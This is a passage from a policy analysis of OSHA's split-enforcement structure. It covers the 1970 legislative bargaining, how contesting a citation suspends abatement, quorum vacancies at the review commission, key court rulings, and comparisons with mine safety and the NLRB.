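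Both sides claimed to have won. The Chamber of Commerce spoke of "a substantial victory" for people in industry who wanted a fair law, and the AFL-CIO's president, George Meany, called the Act a long step toward a safe workplace. Neither statement is strong evidence of who won, because lobbyists have to work with the agency afterwards and seldom announce that they lost.

### Research, the states and the deadlines

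According to OSHA's account of its thirtieth anniversary, the Act created a third permanent body besides OSHA and the review commission, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), and placed it in HEW. NIOSH does research, publishes a list of toxic substances, trains specialists and recommends standards, but only the Secretary of Labor can issue them. A NIOSH scientist who finds that a solvent damages the liver therefore has to persuade another department to issue a standard.

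The labor-backed bills also separated research from regulation, even though the division looks like a way to weaken an agency. Johnson's bill had already left the science to HEW, and the Democratic bills of 1970 required HEW to publish the list of toxic substances. Nixon's bill put research there as well. The Public Health Service had the doctors and the laboratories, and it had guarded its territory while the bill was being prepared. The split owes more to that rivalry than to any demand from business.

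The states' part in the program has a more suspicious history. Under the Act, a state may run its own safety program, with federal subsidy and supervision, if it meets federal standards. Every bill since Johnson's had allowed something similar, although supporters had a low opinion of the states. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, told the Senate that only four states had adequate standards. The country had 1,800 state safety inspectors and 2,800 game wardens, according to a letter signed by a group of scientists and former cabinet members, which Muskie put in the Congressional Record to argue for the Democratic bill (Muskie, 1970).

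State governments lobbied for the arrangement, and business backed them. *Liberalism at Work* quotes a steel industry lobbyist's later explanation of that support: "Everyone knew that the State commissions were in bed with industry." He expected state programs to act as a "safety valve" for employers. The states got less than they had asked for, because they had to follow federal standards and accept federal supervision.

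Deadlines protected the Democratic side. Nixon's bill would have taken effect only after three years. Muskie said the Democratic bill would let the Secretary of Labor set and enforce new national standards within two years. The final Act gave the Secretary two years to adopt existing federal standards and "consensus" standards, which private bodies had written, without the usual hearings. For a new standard, the Secretary had 60 days after the hearing or comment period to issue the rule or decide against it.

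Supporters had reason to want deadlines in the statute. They had insisted on the Labor Department, but the Republican appointee who ran it had lobbied for a different bill. This is an example of what Moe calls political uncertainty. The two-year deadline also had a drawback for supporters, because the quickest way for OSHA to meet it was to adopt the consensus standards, many of which industry groups had devised.

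### Did business impose the fragments?

Moe described OSHA's structure as "ingeniously fragmented" and held business responsible. The bargaining partly supports this account. Employers won an independent commission to rule on contested citations, over union opposition. They also won a provision that judges, rather than inspectors, would decide whether to close dangerous plants.

Employers asked for a more divided system than they got, and most of the divisions in the final law came from others, so it overstates their role to say they imposed OSHA's structure. The unions' own bills had already put research in another department and allowed state programs. Congress left out the division business wanted most, a standards board outside the Labor Department. *Liberalism at Work* concludes that business had to accept a program it had rejected outright in 1968, and that the final Act was far stronger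 than Johnson's bill.

If employers had cared only about fair trials, a review commission would have satisfied them. Yet they also fought for the standards board until the conference removed it, even though writing a general rule involves no trial and, as Javits pointed out, an industry could challenge a rule in court whoever had written it. Dominick argued for both bodies on the ground that giving one official every power invites abuse. The business lobby's behavior suggests a simpler explanation, that it did not want a union ally in charge of anything it could place elsewhere.

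A company could distrust the Labor Department without wanting safety regulation to fail. The companies that met in 1967 were ready to accept federal rules from some other agency. They may have wanted a neutral regulator, or they may have expected the other agency to be timid, and the Public Health Service did have a record of avoiding regulation.

Javits does not seem to have been trying to sabotage the agency. In 1969 he had proposed a single board with both rulemaking and judging power, and the next year he accepted the unions' position on rulemaking, the more important of the two. He also inserted the clause that limits health standards to what is "feasible". Industry had wanted much more explicit protection against expensive rules, and *Liberalism at Work* argues that both sides knew his wording did not provide it. His sincerity does not rule out Moe's explanation of the commission, which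 does not depend on the motives of whoever writes the concession into the bill. Javits told the Senate that business wanted the commission "very much", and he thought the bill needed it to pass without a fight.

### What the record shows about intent

The claim that opponents meant OSHA to fail has the least evidence. In the one private message available from the time, Secretary of Commerce Maurice Stans wrote to the Labor Department in March 1969 with employers' remaining worries about the planned bill. Employers wanted federal standards to come only from privately developed ones, and they wanted mandatory economic reviews to hold down the cost. The message shows that they wanted fewer and cheaper rules. The steel lobbyist's remark comes closer to an admission, but he made it years later, and it concerns the state programs rather than the commission.

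The 1970 votes cannot confirm or rule out the claim that OSHA's weakness came later, through budgets or hostile administrators.

The record best supports the claim that bargaining produced the structure and that nobody chose the result as a whole. The committee bill left the commission out, a substitute that included it lost by two votes, and an amendment then added it, after which only three senators voted against the bill. People also warned at the time that divided authority would cause trouble. Muskie called independent boards "cumbersome, inefficient, and overly responsive to business pressures", and the signers of a letter he read into the record praised the Democratic bill for avoiding "administrative fragmentation". The unions argued that separating rulemaking from prosecution would cripple policymaking. Most of these warnings were about boards with power over standards, so they count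 for less against a commission that only judged cases. Some people wanted the commission, and others accepted it to get a law. Whether it also predictably weakened OSHA depends on what happens to a citation when an employer contests it.

The compromise left the Labor Department and the commission arguing in court for a decade over which one had authority to interpret the law. This seems to have been an accident. Employers had asked for a judge outside the Labor Department, but there is no sign that any of them asked for two agencies with competing claims to that authority. Javits told the Senate that the commission would have the same type of authority as the FTC, which also makes policy, but his amendment left policy with the Secretary of Labor. Federal appeals courts later had to decide whether the commission could appear before them to defend its own rulings, and some said yes because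 of Javits's comparison. In 1980 the Third Circuit said no, noting that Javits's 1969 bill had provided lawyers to defend the board's decisions against the Labor Department and his 1970 amendment had not. Mintz, a senior Labor Department lawyer for workplace safety during these disputes, reports that most circuits came to agree with the department.

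## What happens when an employer contests an OSHA citation

Suppose a company with 40 employees stamps metal brackets on a mechanical press. An OSHA inspector finds that the press has no guard, so the operator can put a hand between the dies while the ram is coming down. The company and its costs are fictional, but the legal steps and waiting times are real.

### From the inspection to the hearing

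The inspector reports to an OSHA area office, and its director decides whether to issue a citation. OSHA must issue any citation within six months of the violation. Here the director calls the missing guard a serious violation, proposes a penalty of $12,000 and gives the company 30 days to fit a guard. The maximum for a serious violation in 2026 is $16,550, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA penalty amounts won't increase in 2026* (2026).

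The company now has 15 working days, normally three weeks, to send the Labor Department notice that it is contesting the citation. It can dispute the violation itself, or only the penalty or the repair deadline. If it does nothing, the citation becomes a final order of the review commission without any commissioner looking at it. The press operators and their union have the same 15 days, but they can object only that the company has too long to fix the hazard. If the company contests the citation, they can join the case as parties.

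Most inspections do not lead to a contest. OSHA completed 30,283 inspections in fiscal year 2025, and the commission received 1,615 new cases, about one for every 19 inspections, according to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026). The contest rate is higher among cited employers, since many inspections end without a citation.

The Labor Department passes the notice to the commission, whose chief administrative law judge assigns the case to one of the commission's judges. The assignment usually comes about 60 days after the commission dockets the case, because the parties often ask for more time to file their first papers. As in a small civil trial, the Secretary of Labor's lawyers file a complaint, the company answers it, and each side can demand documents from the other.

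At the hearing, the government has to prove that a guarding rule applied to the press, that the company broke it, that workers were exposed to the danger, and that the company knew about the missing guard or would have known with reasonable care. The company might reply that the operator had removed the guard against its instructions, or that nobody could do the work with a guard in place. The judge can uphold the citation, change it or cancel it.

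The judge also sets the penalty, because the Secretary can only propose one. The Act requires the commission to consider the size of the business, the gravity of the violation, the employer's good faith and its history of violations, as Foulke and Strickler explained in *The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), written when Foulke was the commission's chairman. The judge could reduce the proposed $12,000 to $4,000 even while agreeing with OSHA about everything else.

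Very few cases reach a hearing. The judges closed 1,753 cases in fiscal 2025, only 23 of them after a hearing. Another 26 ended through settlement conferences, which the commission requires when the proposed penalties total $205,000 or more. Most of the other 1,704 presumably closed because the two sides settled or one of them gave up.

How long this takes depends on the kind of case. The commission has a simplified track for cases with few alleged violations and proposed penalties of no more than $20,000, and in fiscal 2025 its judges finished all of those within a year. The press case would probably qualify, though only 19 percent of new cases were put on that track. The judges finished 96 percent of ordinary cases within 17 months and 91 percent of complex ones within 20. These time limits are the commission's own targets, and the typical case may finish much sooner.

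A year or so is not slow for litigation. But during that year the company has no legal duty to guard the press.

### What a contest does to the duty to fix the hazard

If a company contests a citation in "good faith and not solely for delay or avoidance of penalties", in the Act's words, the abatement period, the time it has to correct the hazard, does not start until the commission issues a final order. Foulke and Strickler describe this as suspending both the obligation to pay and the obligation to repair. So a company that contests on the last permitted day and loses a year later still has its original 30 days to fit the guard.

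A good-faith contest also suspends the deadline for fixing the hazard, so while it lasts OSHA can't use its strongest penalty against a company that ignores a citation. If the company had accepted the citation and then left the press unguarded, OSHA could have proposed a penalty of up to $16,550 for every day past the deadline.

A rough calculation shows the incentive. Let *s* be what the company saves each week by running the press without a guard, *T* the number of weeks that the contest lasts, *R* the amount by which it expects the contest to reduce the penalty, and *L* its legal costs. Contesting pays if

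*sT* + *R* > *L*.

Suppose that a guard would slow production at a cost of $400 a week, the contest lasts 60 weeks, and lawyers cost $10,000. By contesting, the company saves $24,000 on production and ends up $14,000 ahead, even if it is certain to lose and the judge leaves the penalty unchanged (*R* = 0). The savings from delay cover the legal costs after 25 weeks. If a one-time repair would fix the hazard with no ongoing cost, *s* is close to zero and the incentive to delay almost disappears. The incentive is therefore strongest where safety measures slow the work down.

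Contesting also helps a company that expects to be cited again. A "repeated" violation carries a maximum penalty of $165,514 instead of $16,550, but OSHA can generally classify a violation as repeated only if an earlier citation for something similar has already become final. The press citation does not count while the contest is open.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the press will crush a worker's hand in the meantime, which would be expensive for the company. Many employers probably fix the hazard anyway and contest only the penalty, and an employer that wants to stay on good terms with its insurer has reason to. The commission's caseload figures count cases, not hazards, so they don't show how many employers leave a dangerous machine running while they litigate.

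The good-faith condition does little to stop an employer from contesting a citation to gain time, because it excludes only contests brought solely for delay. A company with one arguable defense can meet the condition even if it also has several bad motives. To show that delay was the only motive, the government would have to prove what the managers were thinking, in a proceeding before the same judges, and the underlying case might be over by then.

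OSHA can act faster by seeking a court order against an imminent danger, but that requires a separate lawsuit in which the government must show that the danger cannot wait for the ordinary process. For most cited hazards, the practical alternative is to settle. The suspended repair deadline gives the employer bargaining power, because OSHA's lawyers may accept a lower penalty to get a guard on the press next week instead of next year.

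### Commissioners and empty seats

If the company loses before the judge, it has up to 20 days after the commission dockets the decision to ask the three commissioners to review it. OSHA can do the same if it loses. The commissioners don't have to grant review, but any one of them can take up a case within 30 days of docketing, with or without a request, which normally reopens the whole case. If none of them does, the judge's decision becomes final and the 30 days for fitting the guard begin.

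The losing side then has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. The company can file in the circuit where the violation happened, the circuit where it has its main office, or the District of Columbia Circuit. The Secretary of Labor can use only the first two. The appeal does not suspend the order unless the court says so.

The timetable depends on the commission having at least two members, the number needed for a quorum and for any decision. Commissioners' six-year terms end on fixed dates, and they cannot stay on until a successor arrives.

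A single commissioner can select a case for review without a quorum, according to *New Challenges Loom for OSHA and OSHRC Amid Quorum Issues*, by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. But nobody can decide the case until the Senate confirms a second member. Until then the judge's order is not final, and the company can leave the press as it is. If all three seats are empty, nobody can select the case, so the judge's decision becomes final after 30 days and the company has to fit the guard or persuade an appeals court to intervene. The judge's order in a new case can therefore take effect sooner when the commission is empty than when it has one member.

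Cynthia Attwood was the review commission's only member throughout fiscal 2024, when it took up 12 cases and decided none. In December 2024 two House Democrats, Bobby Scott and Alma Adams, asked her to stop selecting cases until the commission had its other members back, as Bloomberg Law reported in *House Democrats Raise Concern for OSHRC Backlog, Judge Vacancies* (2024). They were concerned that employees at the workplaces in those cases might be in real danger. But Attwood had a reason to keep selecting cases, because otherwise judges' decisions that she thought were wrong would have become final.

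The commission has lost its quorum repeatedly. In August 2017 the Senate confirmed two members, which restored a quorum and gave the commission its full membership for the first time in over two years, according to a statement by the new chairman, Heather MacDougall, on OSHRC's website. The commission lost its quorum again on April 27, 2019, and the Senate restored it on January 9, 2020, according to Safety+Health's *OSHRC fully staffed again after Senate confirms two nominees*. The commission had issued its last final decision on March 28, 2019, so employers and OSHA went more than nine months without one.

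The commission has lacked a quorum since around April 2023, when Commissioner Amanda Wood Laihow's term ended. Attwood's term ended two years later, leaving at least 32 cases pending, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Sole Safety Review Commissioner Retires, Halting Panel Functions* (2025). The commission then had no members for about six months. Jonathan Snare took office on November 3, 2025, and was still the only member in the summer of 2026. President Trump had nominated Michael Doyle to a second seat, but the Senate had not confirmed him as of early August. Between April 2019 and July 2026, the commission lacked a quorum a little over half the time.

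OSHRC's figures for the review level show the effect:

| Fiscal year | Cases added | Cases closed | Waiting at year's end | Average age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 18 | 17 | 20 | 12 months |
| 2024 | 12 | 0 | 32 | 16 months |
| 2025 | 2 | 1 | 33 | 26 months |

The parties settled the one case that closed in 2025. By September 2025, 59 percent of the waiting cases were more than two years old. The commission's April 2026 budget request assumed that it would have a quorum before the end of September and would close 11 cases in the fiscal year. At the end of July 2026, 36 cases were waiting, and no cases were added or closed that month, according to OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026).

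The oldest case is against the Midvale Paper Box Company, which the commission docketed for review in October 2021. OSHRC's *Commissioners' Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026) indicates that the parties have finished filing their arguments. The commission had a quorum for the first year and a half after docketing, so the vacancies don't fully explain the delay. OSHRC points out that two members may deadlock and that its cases have become more complex.

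If the press case had joined this queue, it might have waited at least another 26 months, the average age of the pending cases in September 2025. At $400 a week, that delay would save the company about another $45,000. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025), which focused on meatpacking plants, reported that companies did not have to pay the fines or make the safety changes while their cases were pending.

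The backlog is small. Its thirty-six cases equal about 2 percent of the contests that employers bring in a year, and the judges kept working and closed more cases in fiscal 2025 than they received. Some of the waiting appeals may be OSHA's, against judges who cancelled its citations, and in those cases the delay hurts OSHA in a different way.

The greater harm may be to everyone else who has to follow the rules. Under the commission's case law, a judge's decision that no commissioner reviewed binds only the parties. If one judge accepts a certain kind of press guard and another rejects it, only the commission or the Supreme Court can settle the matter for the whole country, according to Foulke and Strickler, and the commission cannot do so without a quorum.

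Senator Javits's 1970 amendment included the two-vote requirement, but nothing in the record suggests that he or the business lobby was counting on vacancies. Multi-member commissions commonly have a quorum rule. It was unusual to combine one with a rule that leaves the hazard in place until the commission has acted, and the combination predictably means that a vacancy helps an employer who wants to delay fixing the hazard.

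### Who decides what a rule means

The long fight between OSHA and the commission over final authority centered on whether the commission was only a court for safety disputes or could also make safety policy through its decisions, as the National Labor Relations Board does for labor law. Foulke and Strickler took the more ambitious view, writing that the commission had a duty to develop a national body of safety law. In a 1979 case, the commission had even claimed that it did not have to follow the federal appeals courts when it disagreed with them, and that only the Supreme Court could permanently overrule it. An appeals court reversed that decision two years later.

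The Supreme Court first limited the commission's powers in *Cuyahoga Valley Railway v. United Transportation Union* (1985). OSHA had cited a railroad, the railroad contested the citation, and the workers' union joined the case. At the hearing, the Secretary of Labor asked to withdraw the citation, arguing that OSHA had no jurisdiction over the safety conditions. The judge allowed the withdrawal over the union's objections. The commission took up the case and told the judge to consider those objections. An appeals court ruled that the commission could do this because the litigation was already well advanced.

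The justices disagreed, holding that the decision to withdraw a citation belongs to the Secretary and that the commission cannot review it. The commission is a "neutral arbiter" of citations the Secretary wants to enforce, and its role does not include supervising the prosecutor. In the press case, OSHA could drop the citation on the morning of the hearing, and neither the operator nor the commission could stop it. The split therefore checks OSHA only when it is too harsh, not when it is too lenient.

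The ruling did not settle whose reading prevails when OSHA and the commission interpret a rule differently. They had disagreed in this way in the CF&I Steel respirator case, and the Tenth Circuit had backed the commission, reasoning that the power to judge "necessarily encompasses the power to 'declare' the law".

In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously held that when the Secretary and the commission both offer reasonable readings of an ambiguous safety rule, courts must accept the Secretary's. Justice Marshall's main reasons were that the Secretary's department writes the rules, so it is better placed to know their purpose, and that it sees far more workplaces than the commission. The commission hears only contested cases, and in fiscal 2025 there were roughly nineteen inspections for each new contest.

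Suppose the rule on presses were unclear about whether a two-hand control, which makes the operator press two buttons at once to bring the ram down, counts as a guard. The company has a two-hand control and argues that it counts. Even if the commission finds the company's reading more natural, OSHA wins on that point as long as its own reading is reasonable. The commission still decides whether the control worked, who used the press and how large the penalty should be.

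Marshall left the employer some protection. The Secretary's reading has to be reasonable, and a court can consider whether the department has been consistent and whether employers had fair notice of it. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a case about veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court went further and told judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if they have used every ordinary method of interpretation and still find the rule genuinely ambiguous. That gives the company in the press case a better chance than it would have had in 1991.

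*Martin* removed much of the policy conflict from split enforcement but somewhat weakened its purpose. Business wanted a judge who did not answer to the Labor Department, and that judge must now adopt the department's view of an ambiguous rule if it is reasonable. The courts took twenty years to settle this, though Congress could have done so with one sentence in the Act.

A more recent case could change this system. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud, because the Seventh Amendment entitled the accused to a jury. Employers cited by OSHA do not get a jury either. Two companies penalized over worker deaths claimed that right in *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977) and lost.

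The majority in *Jarkesy* criticized *Atlas Roofing* but did not overrule it. It distinguished the two cases because fraud is an old common-law wrong, whereas the workplace safety law created new duties, such as the duty to comply with OSHA's standards. Under that reasoning, a citation for an unguarded press under a detailed technical standard is less open to challenge than one under the Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards and looks more like the basis for an ordinary negligence claim.

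If a court extended the ruling, the Labor Department might have to seek penalties in front of federal juries, and contests could take longer. The commission might keep its power over orders to fix hazards, because the jury right concerns money penalties. Ogletree Deakins also thought employers might be able to dispute the authority of the commission's judges, because the rules that protect such judges from being fired are in legal doubt. For now, contests run as they did before 2024.

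### The case for an independent judge

Someone who has spent months building a case against the press company is poorly placed to judge whether the case is good. In a 1941 passage that Mintz quotes, a committee President Franklin Roosevelt appointed to study federal agencies wrote that an advocate who "has buried himself in one side of an issue" cannot judge it dispassionately. He may also remember things from the investigation that nobody tested at the hearing.

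Agencies that both prosecute and judge cases usually keep the two staffs apart, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts agency heads from this separation. A member of the Federal Trade Commission may take part in an investigation and later vote on the same case. If Congress had kept all of OSHA's work inside the Labor Department, an official who had ordered a campaign against unguarded presses could have had the final say on whether this company broke the rule. Even if the official had been fair, the company would have had no way of knowing.

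If a company did not get an impartial first hearing, the appeals court would not fix that, which seems to be the best argument for the commission. The court has to accept findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and it normally cannot consider an objection that the company failed to raise earlier. If the question is whether the operator removed the guard or never had one, whoever hears the witnesses in effect decides the case. The first hearing matters most to a small firm with one $12,000 citation, which cannot afford to take the government to an appeals court anyway.

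There is also a fairness argument for the pause in repairs. Suppose the citation required a $300,000 ventilation system instead of a guard. If the company had to install it at once and then won its case, it would have spent the money for nothing and could hardly expect a refund from the government, so its right to contest the citation would be worth little.

The 1941 committee considered all this and still advised against separate judging agencies. It thought that separating the functions within one agency would remove most of the unfairness, and that a second agency would bring friction and divided responsibility for policy, as happened with OSHA and the commission before *Martin*. The Supreme Court has not required a split either. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), which concerned a state medical board that both investigated and judged a doctor, the Court started from a presumption that officials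 are honest. Congress was free to choose either arrangement, and the Administrative Conference found no good evidence that the split had made decisions fairer.

But fairness to the accused does not require every feature of OSHA's system. An independent judge can hear the press case even if the company has to guard the press in the meantime. Congress could have required companies to make repairs while a case is pending, and let the judge suspend that requirement for a company with a serious defense and a large repair bill. The ventilation case would qualify for a suspension, but the press case would not, because a guard is cheap and prevents permanent injuries such as a crushed hand. Congress could also have made a judge's decision final if the commissioners fail to act on it within, say, a year, and the losing side could still have gone to the court of appeals.

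Contested cases would have been delayed even without the commission, and Javits may have been right that the committee's bill would have made them slower still. The weakness in the press case comes mainly from the rule that the employer need not fix the machine until the final administrative decision. Congress did not repeat that rule when it gave mine safety its own review commission in 1977.

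## The same split in mine safety and labor law

Congress has separated prosecutors from judges in other fields too, and comparing them with OSHA gives some idea of how much trouble the separation itself causes. Mine safety is the closest match. The Mine Act of 1977 put a new inspection agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), in the Labor Department and gave contested cases to a separate body, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC). Mintz notes that Congress modeled this closely on OSHA's arrangement. Employers had wanted OSHA's commission in 1970 and unions had resisted it, but the mine safety commission came from senators who wanted tougher enforcement.

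### Supporters who chose a commission

Before 1977 the Interior Department wrote the mine safety rules, inspected the mines and judged operators' appeals, first through its administrative law judges and then through its appeals board. It had also long tried to maximize mineral production, so it was poorly suited to closing dangerous mines. *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* (1977), a report by the Senate Committee on Human Resources, describes the results at the Scotia coal mine, where two methane explosions killed 23 miners and three federal inspectors in March 1976. The committee found that the government had collected the mine's earlier penalties an average of eight to eleven months after the violation, depending on its type.

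Much of the trouble arose because an operator who lost inside the Interior Department could demand that a federal district court hear the whole case again. The courts were reluctant to schedule these trials and the Justice Department was reluctant to pursue them, so in seven years the government collected virtually no penalties through court decisions. Interior's chief lawyer believed about $5 million was tied up in overdue cases. The department therefore accepted low settlements. Its secretary, Cecil Andrus, told the senators that operators too often found it cheaper to pay penalties than to run a mine without violations.

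The committee thought penalties saved lives. Coal operators faced civil penalties and operators of other mines did not. Between 1970 and 1976, deaths per million hours worked fell from 1.05 to 0.40 in coal mines and from 0.43 to 0.33 in the others. This is weak evidence for penalties in particular, because the coal law also had stricter standards and required four times as many inspections of underground mines.

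Under the 1977 bill, as under the OSHA law, a judge from the new commission would hold the only trial, and an appeals court would review the trial record. This explains why supporters wanted one hearing with a binding result, but not why the judges had to work outside the Labor Department, since Congress could have made the department's own decisions binding in the same way. The sponsors probably copied the OSHA law because it was familiar and already included a similar commission.

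The bill's supporters do not seem to have included the commission to win votes. The main sponsor, Harrison Williams, had managed the OSHA bill in 1970. His mine safety bill already included the commission when the labor subcommittee approved it unanimously, and none of the amendments adopted by the full committee concerned the commission. On the Senate floor, opponents attacked the choice of department instead. An amendment to give the program to the Interior Department lost by 58 votes to 25, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 226*. The next day the Senate passed the bill by 78 to 18, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 231*. Supporters may have conceded the commission in advance to avoid a fight like the one in 1970, but with 78 votes they had little need to concede anything.

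They also knew about the problems at OSHA's commission. In *Nomination* (1978), the record of the Senate Committee on Human Resources' hearing on the first five commissioners, Senator Richard Schweiker said that A. E. Lawson, who had been a lawyer for the Steelworkers for twelve years, had "a keen appreciation of the difficulties" with the OSHA commission and would use that knowledge at the new one. Williams called the independent commission one of the essential reforms in the Act.

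### What Congress did differently

Congress copied the split but changed many of the rules around it.

| Feature | OSHA | Mine safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required inspections | No duty to inspect every workplace | At least four a year for each underground mine and two for each surface mine |
| Duty to fix the hazard during a contest | Suspended if the employer contests in good faith | Continues |
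| Imminent danger | The Labor Department has to ask a court for an order | An inspector can order miners out of the area |
| Penalty | The department proposes it and the commission sets it | The same, but every violation must carry a penalty |
| Repeat offenders | Higher maximum fines | An inspector can close part of a mine after a pattern of violations |
| Reviewing a judge's decision | Any one of three commissioners can take up a case | Two of five commissioners must agree to take it up |

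Suppose an inspector finds an unguarded conveyor in a coal mine and gives the operator until the next morning to guard it. The operator can contest the citation and the penalty, but still has to put up the guard. If the operator doesn't, the inspector can order miners out of the affected area, and the 1977 bill added a penalty of up to $1,000 for each day of delay. In the calculation for the unguarded press, most of the company's gain came from postponing the repair. A mine operator can't gain that way, so a contest is worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit, such as a lower penalty.

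The inspection rule matters because the head of MSHA cannot legally skip a quarterly inspection, whereas a head of OSHA who dislikes the program can send inspectors to fewer workplaces. The mining industry has tried to loosen the rule. A vice president of Arch Coal asked a House subcommittee for a program that would exempt mines with good safety records, according to Safety+Health's *Groups propose MSHA program similar to VPP*.

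Mine safety also mostly avoided the dispute over who decides what a rule means. Johnson studied both systems for the Administrative Conference, which reported from his study that mine safety had largely avoided OSHA's conflicts "for a variety of reasons". Mintz points to one likely reason. In 1977 the Senate committee wrote that both the commission and the courts should give weight to the Secretary of Labor's interpretations. This addressed the question that OSHA and its commission had to take to the Supreme Court.

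The two-vote requirement for review also makes vacancies less harmful. The mine commission has had serious problems of its own. GAO's *Mine Safety* (2025), a report by Congress's investigators, found that the commission's leaders had often been disengaged from running it. In May 2026 the National Council for Occupational Safety and Health, a worker safety group, protested the reported firing of Commissioner Moshe Marvit, layoffs and the closure of an office, according to ISHN's *National COSH warns against weakening independent mine safety oversight* (2026). By September the commission had only one of its five seats filled, and it needs three members for a quorum.

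When the mine safety commission has only one member, cases it has already taken up must wait. That member cannot take up new ones, so a judge's decision in a new case becomes final after 40 days. OSHA's commission lacks this safeguard, because a lone member can keep adding cases to the queue.

### The backlog before Upper Big Branch

The mine commission's worst failure was a backlog of appeals. Before 1977, operators of metal and other non-coal mines could appeal closure orders to a review board, but the law imposed no fines for them to dispute, and by 1975 the board had received no appeals. Appeals multiplied after Congress raised the penalties for mine safety violations in 2006, following several fatal accidents.

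The commission had about 2,100 undecided cases in 2006 and about 16,000 in February 2010, according to Hare (2010), a congressman on the House labor committee. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *UMW warns of backlog in safety cases* (2010) gives the starting figure as 2,700. The Senate Appropriations Committee heard in 2010 that operators had contested roughly 7 percent of citations in 2006 and more than 25 percent in 2009. Operators were litigating 67 percent of all penalties, according to the House committee's hearing announcement, quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *House Hearing Tuesday to Examine FMSHRC Backlog* (2010). That figure is probably so much higher because it counts dollars and operators mostly contested the expensive citations.

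Massey Energy, the owner of the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, illustrates the incentive to contest penalties. According to Morrison's *Under review*, it accumulated 10,490 violations and $12.9 million in penalties in 2009, or about $1,230 per violation. If, for illustration, a contest typically cut a penalty by a third, Massey would save about $410 each time, so contesting would pay whenever its lawyers could handle a citation for less than that. Lawyers who handle hundreds of citations might well manage it.

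Contesting citations also postponed the toughest sanction in the Act. Congress wrote the pattern rule in 1977 because the government had no way to make chronic violators such as Scotia comply. Once a mine had an established pattern of violations, an inspector who found another significant one could close the affected part of the mine. But contested citations did not count toward a pattern until they were decided, and by 2010 the wait was about two years. If closing one section of a mine would cost an operator $100,000 of coal a day, avoiding one day of closure would pay for contesting 300 citations at $300 each.

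Cecil Roberts, president of the United Mine Workers, told the House committee on February 23, 2010 that the backlog left the law toothless against the most severe violators, because it was hard to establish a pattern of violations while so many cases were unresolved. He warned that this could lead to another disaster like the one at the Sago mine in 2006. Joseph A. Main, the head of MSHA, told the same hearing that the growing backlog was a serious concern (Main 2010, *Statement of Joseph A. Main*).

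Six weeks later, on April 5, an explosion at Upper Big Branch killed 29 miners. The mine had a long history of violations, as the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2011) said at a hearing a year later. A shorter queue might not have prevented the explosion, since Massey had to fix cited hazards even if it contested the citations, and inspectors could order miners out of any area in imminent danger. But quicker decisions on contested citations were among the 52 recommendations of an inquiry commissioned by West Virginia's governor, according to Safety+Health's *Miller on mine safety*.

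Congress responded by giving the Labor Department $18.2 million, and the department set aside about $15.4 million of it for reducing the backlog, according to a spending plan on the website of FMSHRC. The backlog still grew, from 16,600 cases at the time of the explosion to 18,100. Safety experts said this was because inspectors were writing more citations and companies were fighting harder, according to a news report summarized by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

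A backlog like this can also build up inside a single department, so the separate commission was not necessarily the cause. Senator John Melcher told the 1978 nomination hearing that in the mid-1970s, when the Interior Department still judged its own cases, one of its legal offices took over 10,000 mine safety cases and needed more than a year to get below 3,000. If the Labor Department had judged mine cases itself in 2010, it would still have needed administrative law judges to hear all of them.

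The split may have slowed the response, because the department that was stepping up enforcement could not hire judges for the commission, which had its own budget. Congress paid for four more judges in 2009, after the backlog had grown large. The larger mistake was that the pattern rule did not count citations until they were decided. The government could have counted each citation when an inspector wrote it, and removed it if the operator won.

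### The General Counsel of the labor board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles complaints that employers or unions have broken federal labor law, for example when a company fires a worker for organizing. From 1935 the Board both prosecuted and decided these cases. Employers complained for years about this dual role and said the Board favored unions.

Opponents of the National Labor Relations Board got their chance when Republicans won control of Congress in 1946. The House bill that became the Taft-Hartley Act would have moved investigation and prosecution to a separate agency. The House and Senate settled on a less drastic change, a General Counsel whom the president appoints separately from the Board's members. Unions fought the Act, but Congress passed it in 1947 over President Truman's veto. Opponents of the existing regulator drove this split, as they did OSHA's. But they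 had also argued for it on grounds of fairness, and many lawyers with no stake in labor disputes agreed, so the opponents' support for the split does not show how they hoped it would affect enforcement.

The Act gave the General Counsel sole authority to investigate charges, decide whether to issue a complaint and prosecute the case. The Board decides only the cases that the General Counsel brings. In *NLRB v. United Food & Commercial Workers Union* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lets the General Counsel settle a case informally before the hearing begins, without review by the Board or a court. If the General Counsel decides not to pursue a fired worker's charge, the Board cannot take up the case, even if all five members think the company broke the law. An administration can therefore reduce enforcement substantially through its choice of General Counsel.

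The split did not produce the long fight over policy that OSHA had. Mintz attributes the difference to who makes policy. The Board makes most labor policy by deciding cases, a role it kept after 1947, and the General Counsel has to follow its decisions and cannot appeal them to a court. In workplace safety, the prosecutor makes policy by writing rules and can appeal when the commission decides against it.

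OSHA's commission has resisted its smaller role. After an explosion at an Arcadian Corporation fertilizer plant injured 87 employees, OSHA cited the company for 87 willful violations of the general duty clause, at $50,000 each, or $4.35 million. In 1995, four years after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Martin*, the commission rejected OSHA's reading of the Act. It held that *Martin* covered only OSHA's own rules and that the clause did not allow a separate penalty for each employee. In 1997 an appeals court agreed about the clause but left open whether *Martin* covered more than OSHA's own rules. Mintz, who had been on OSHA's side in these disputes, concluded that a judging body gives up a role in policy less easily than a prosecutor does.

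### What a separate judge does and does not show

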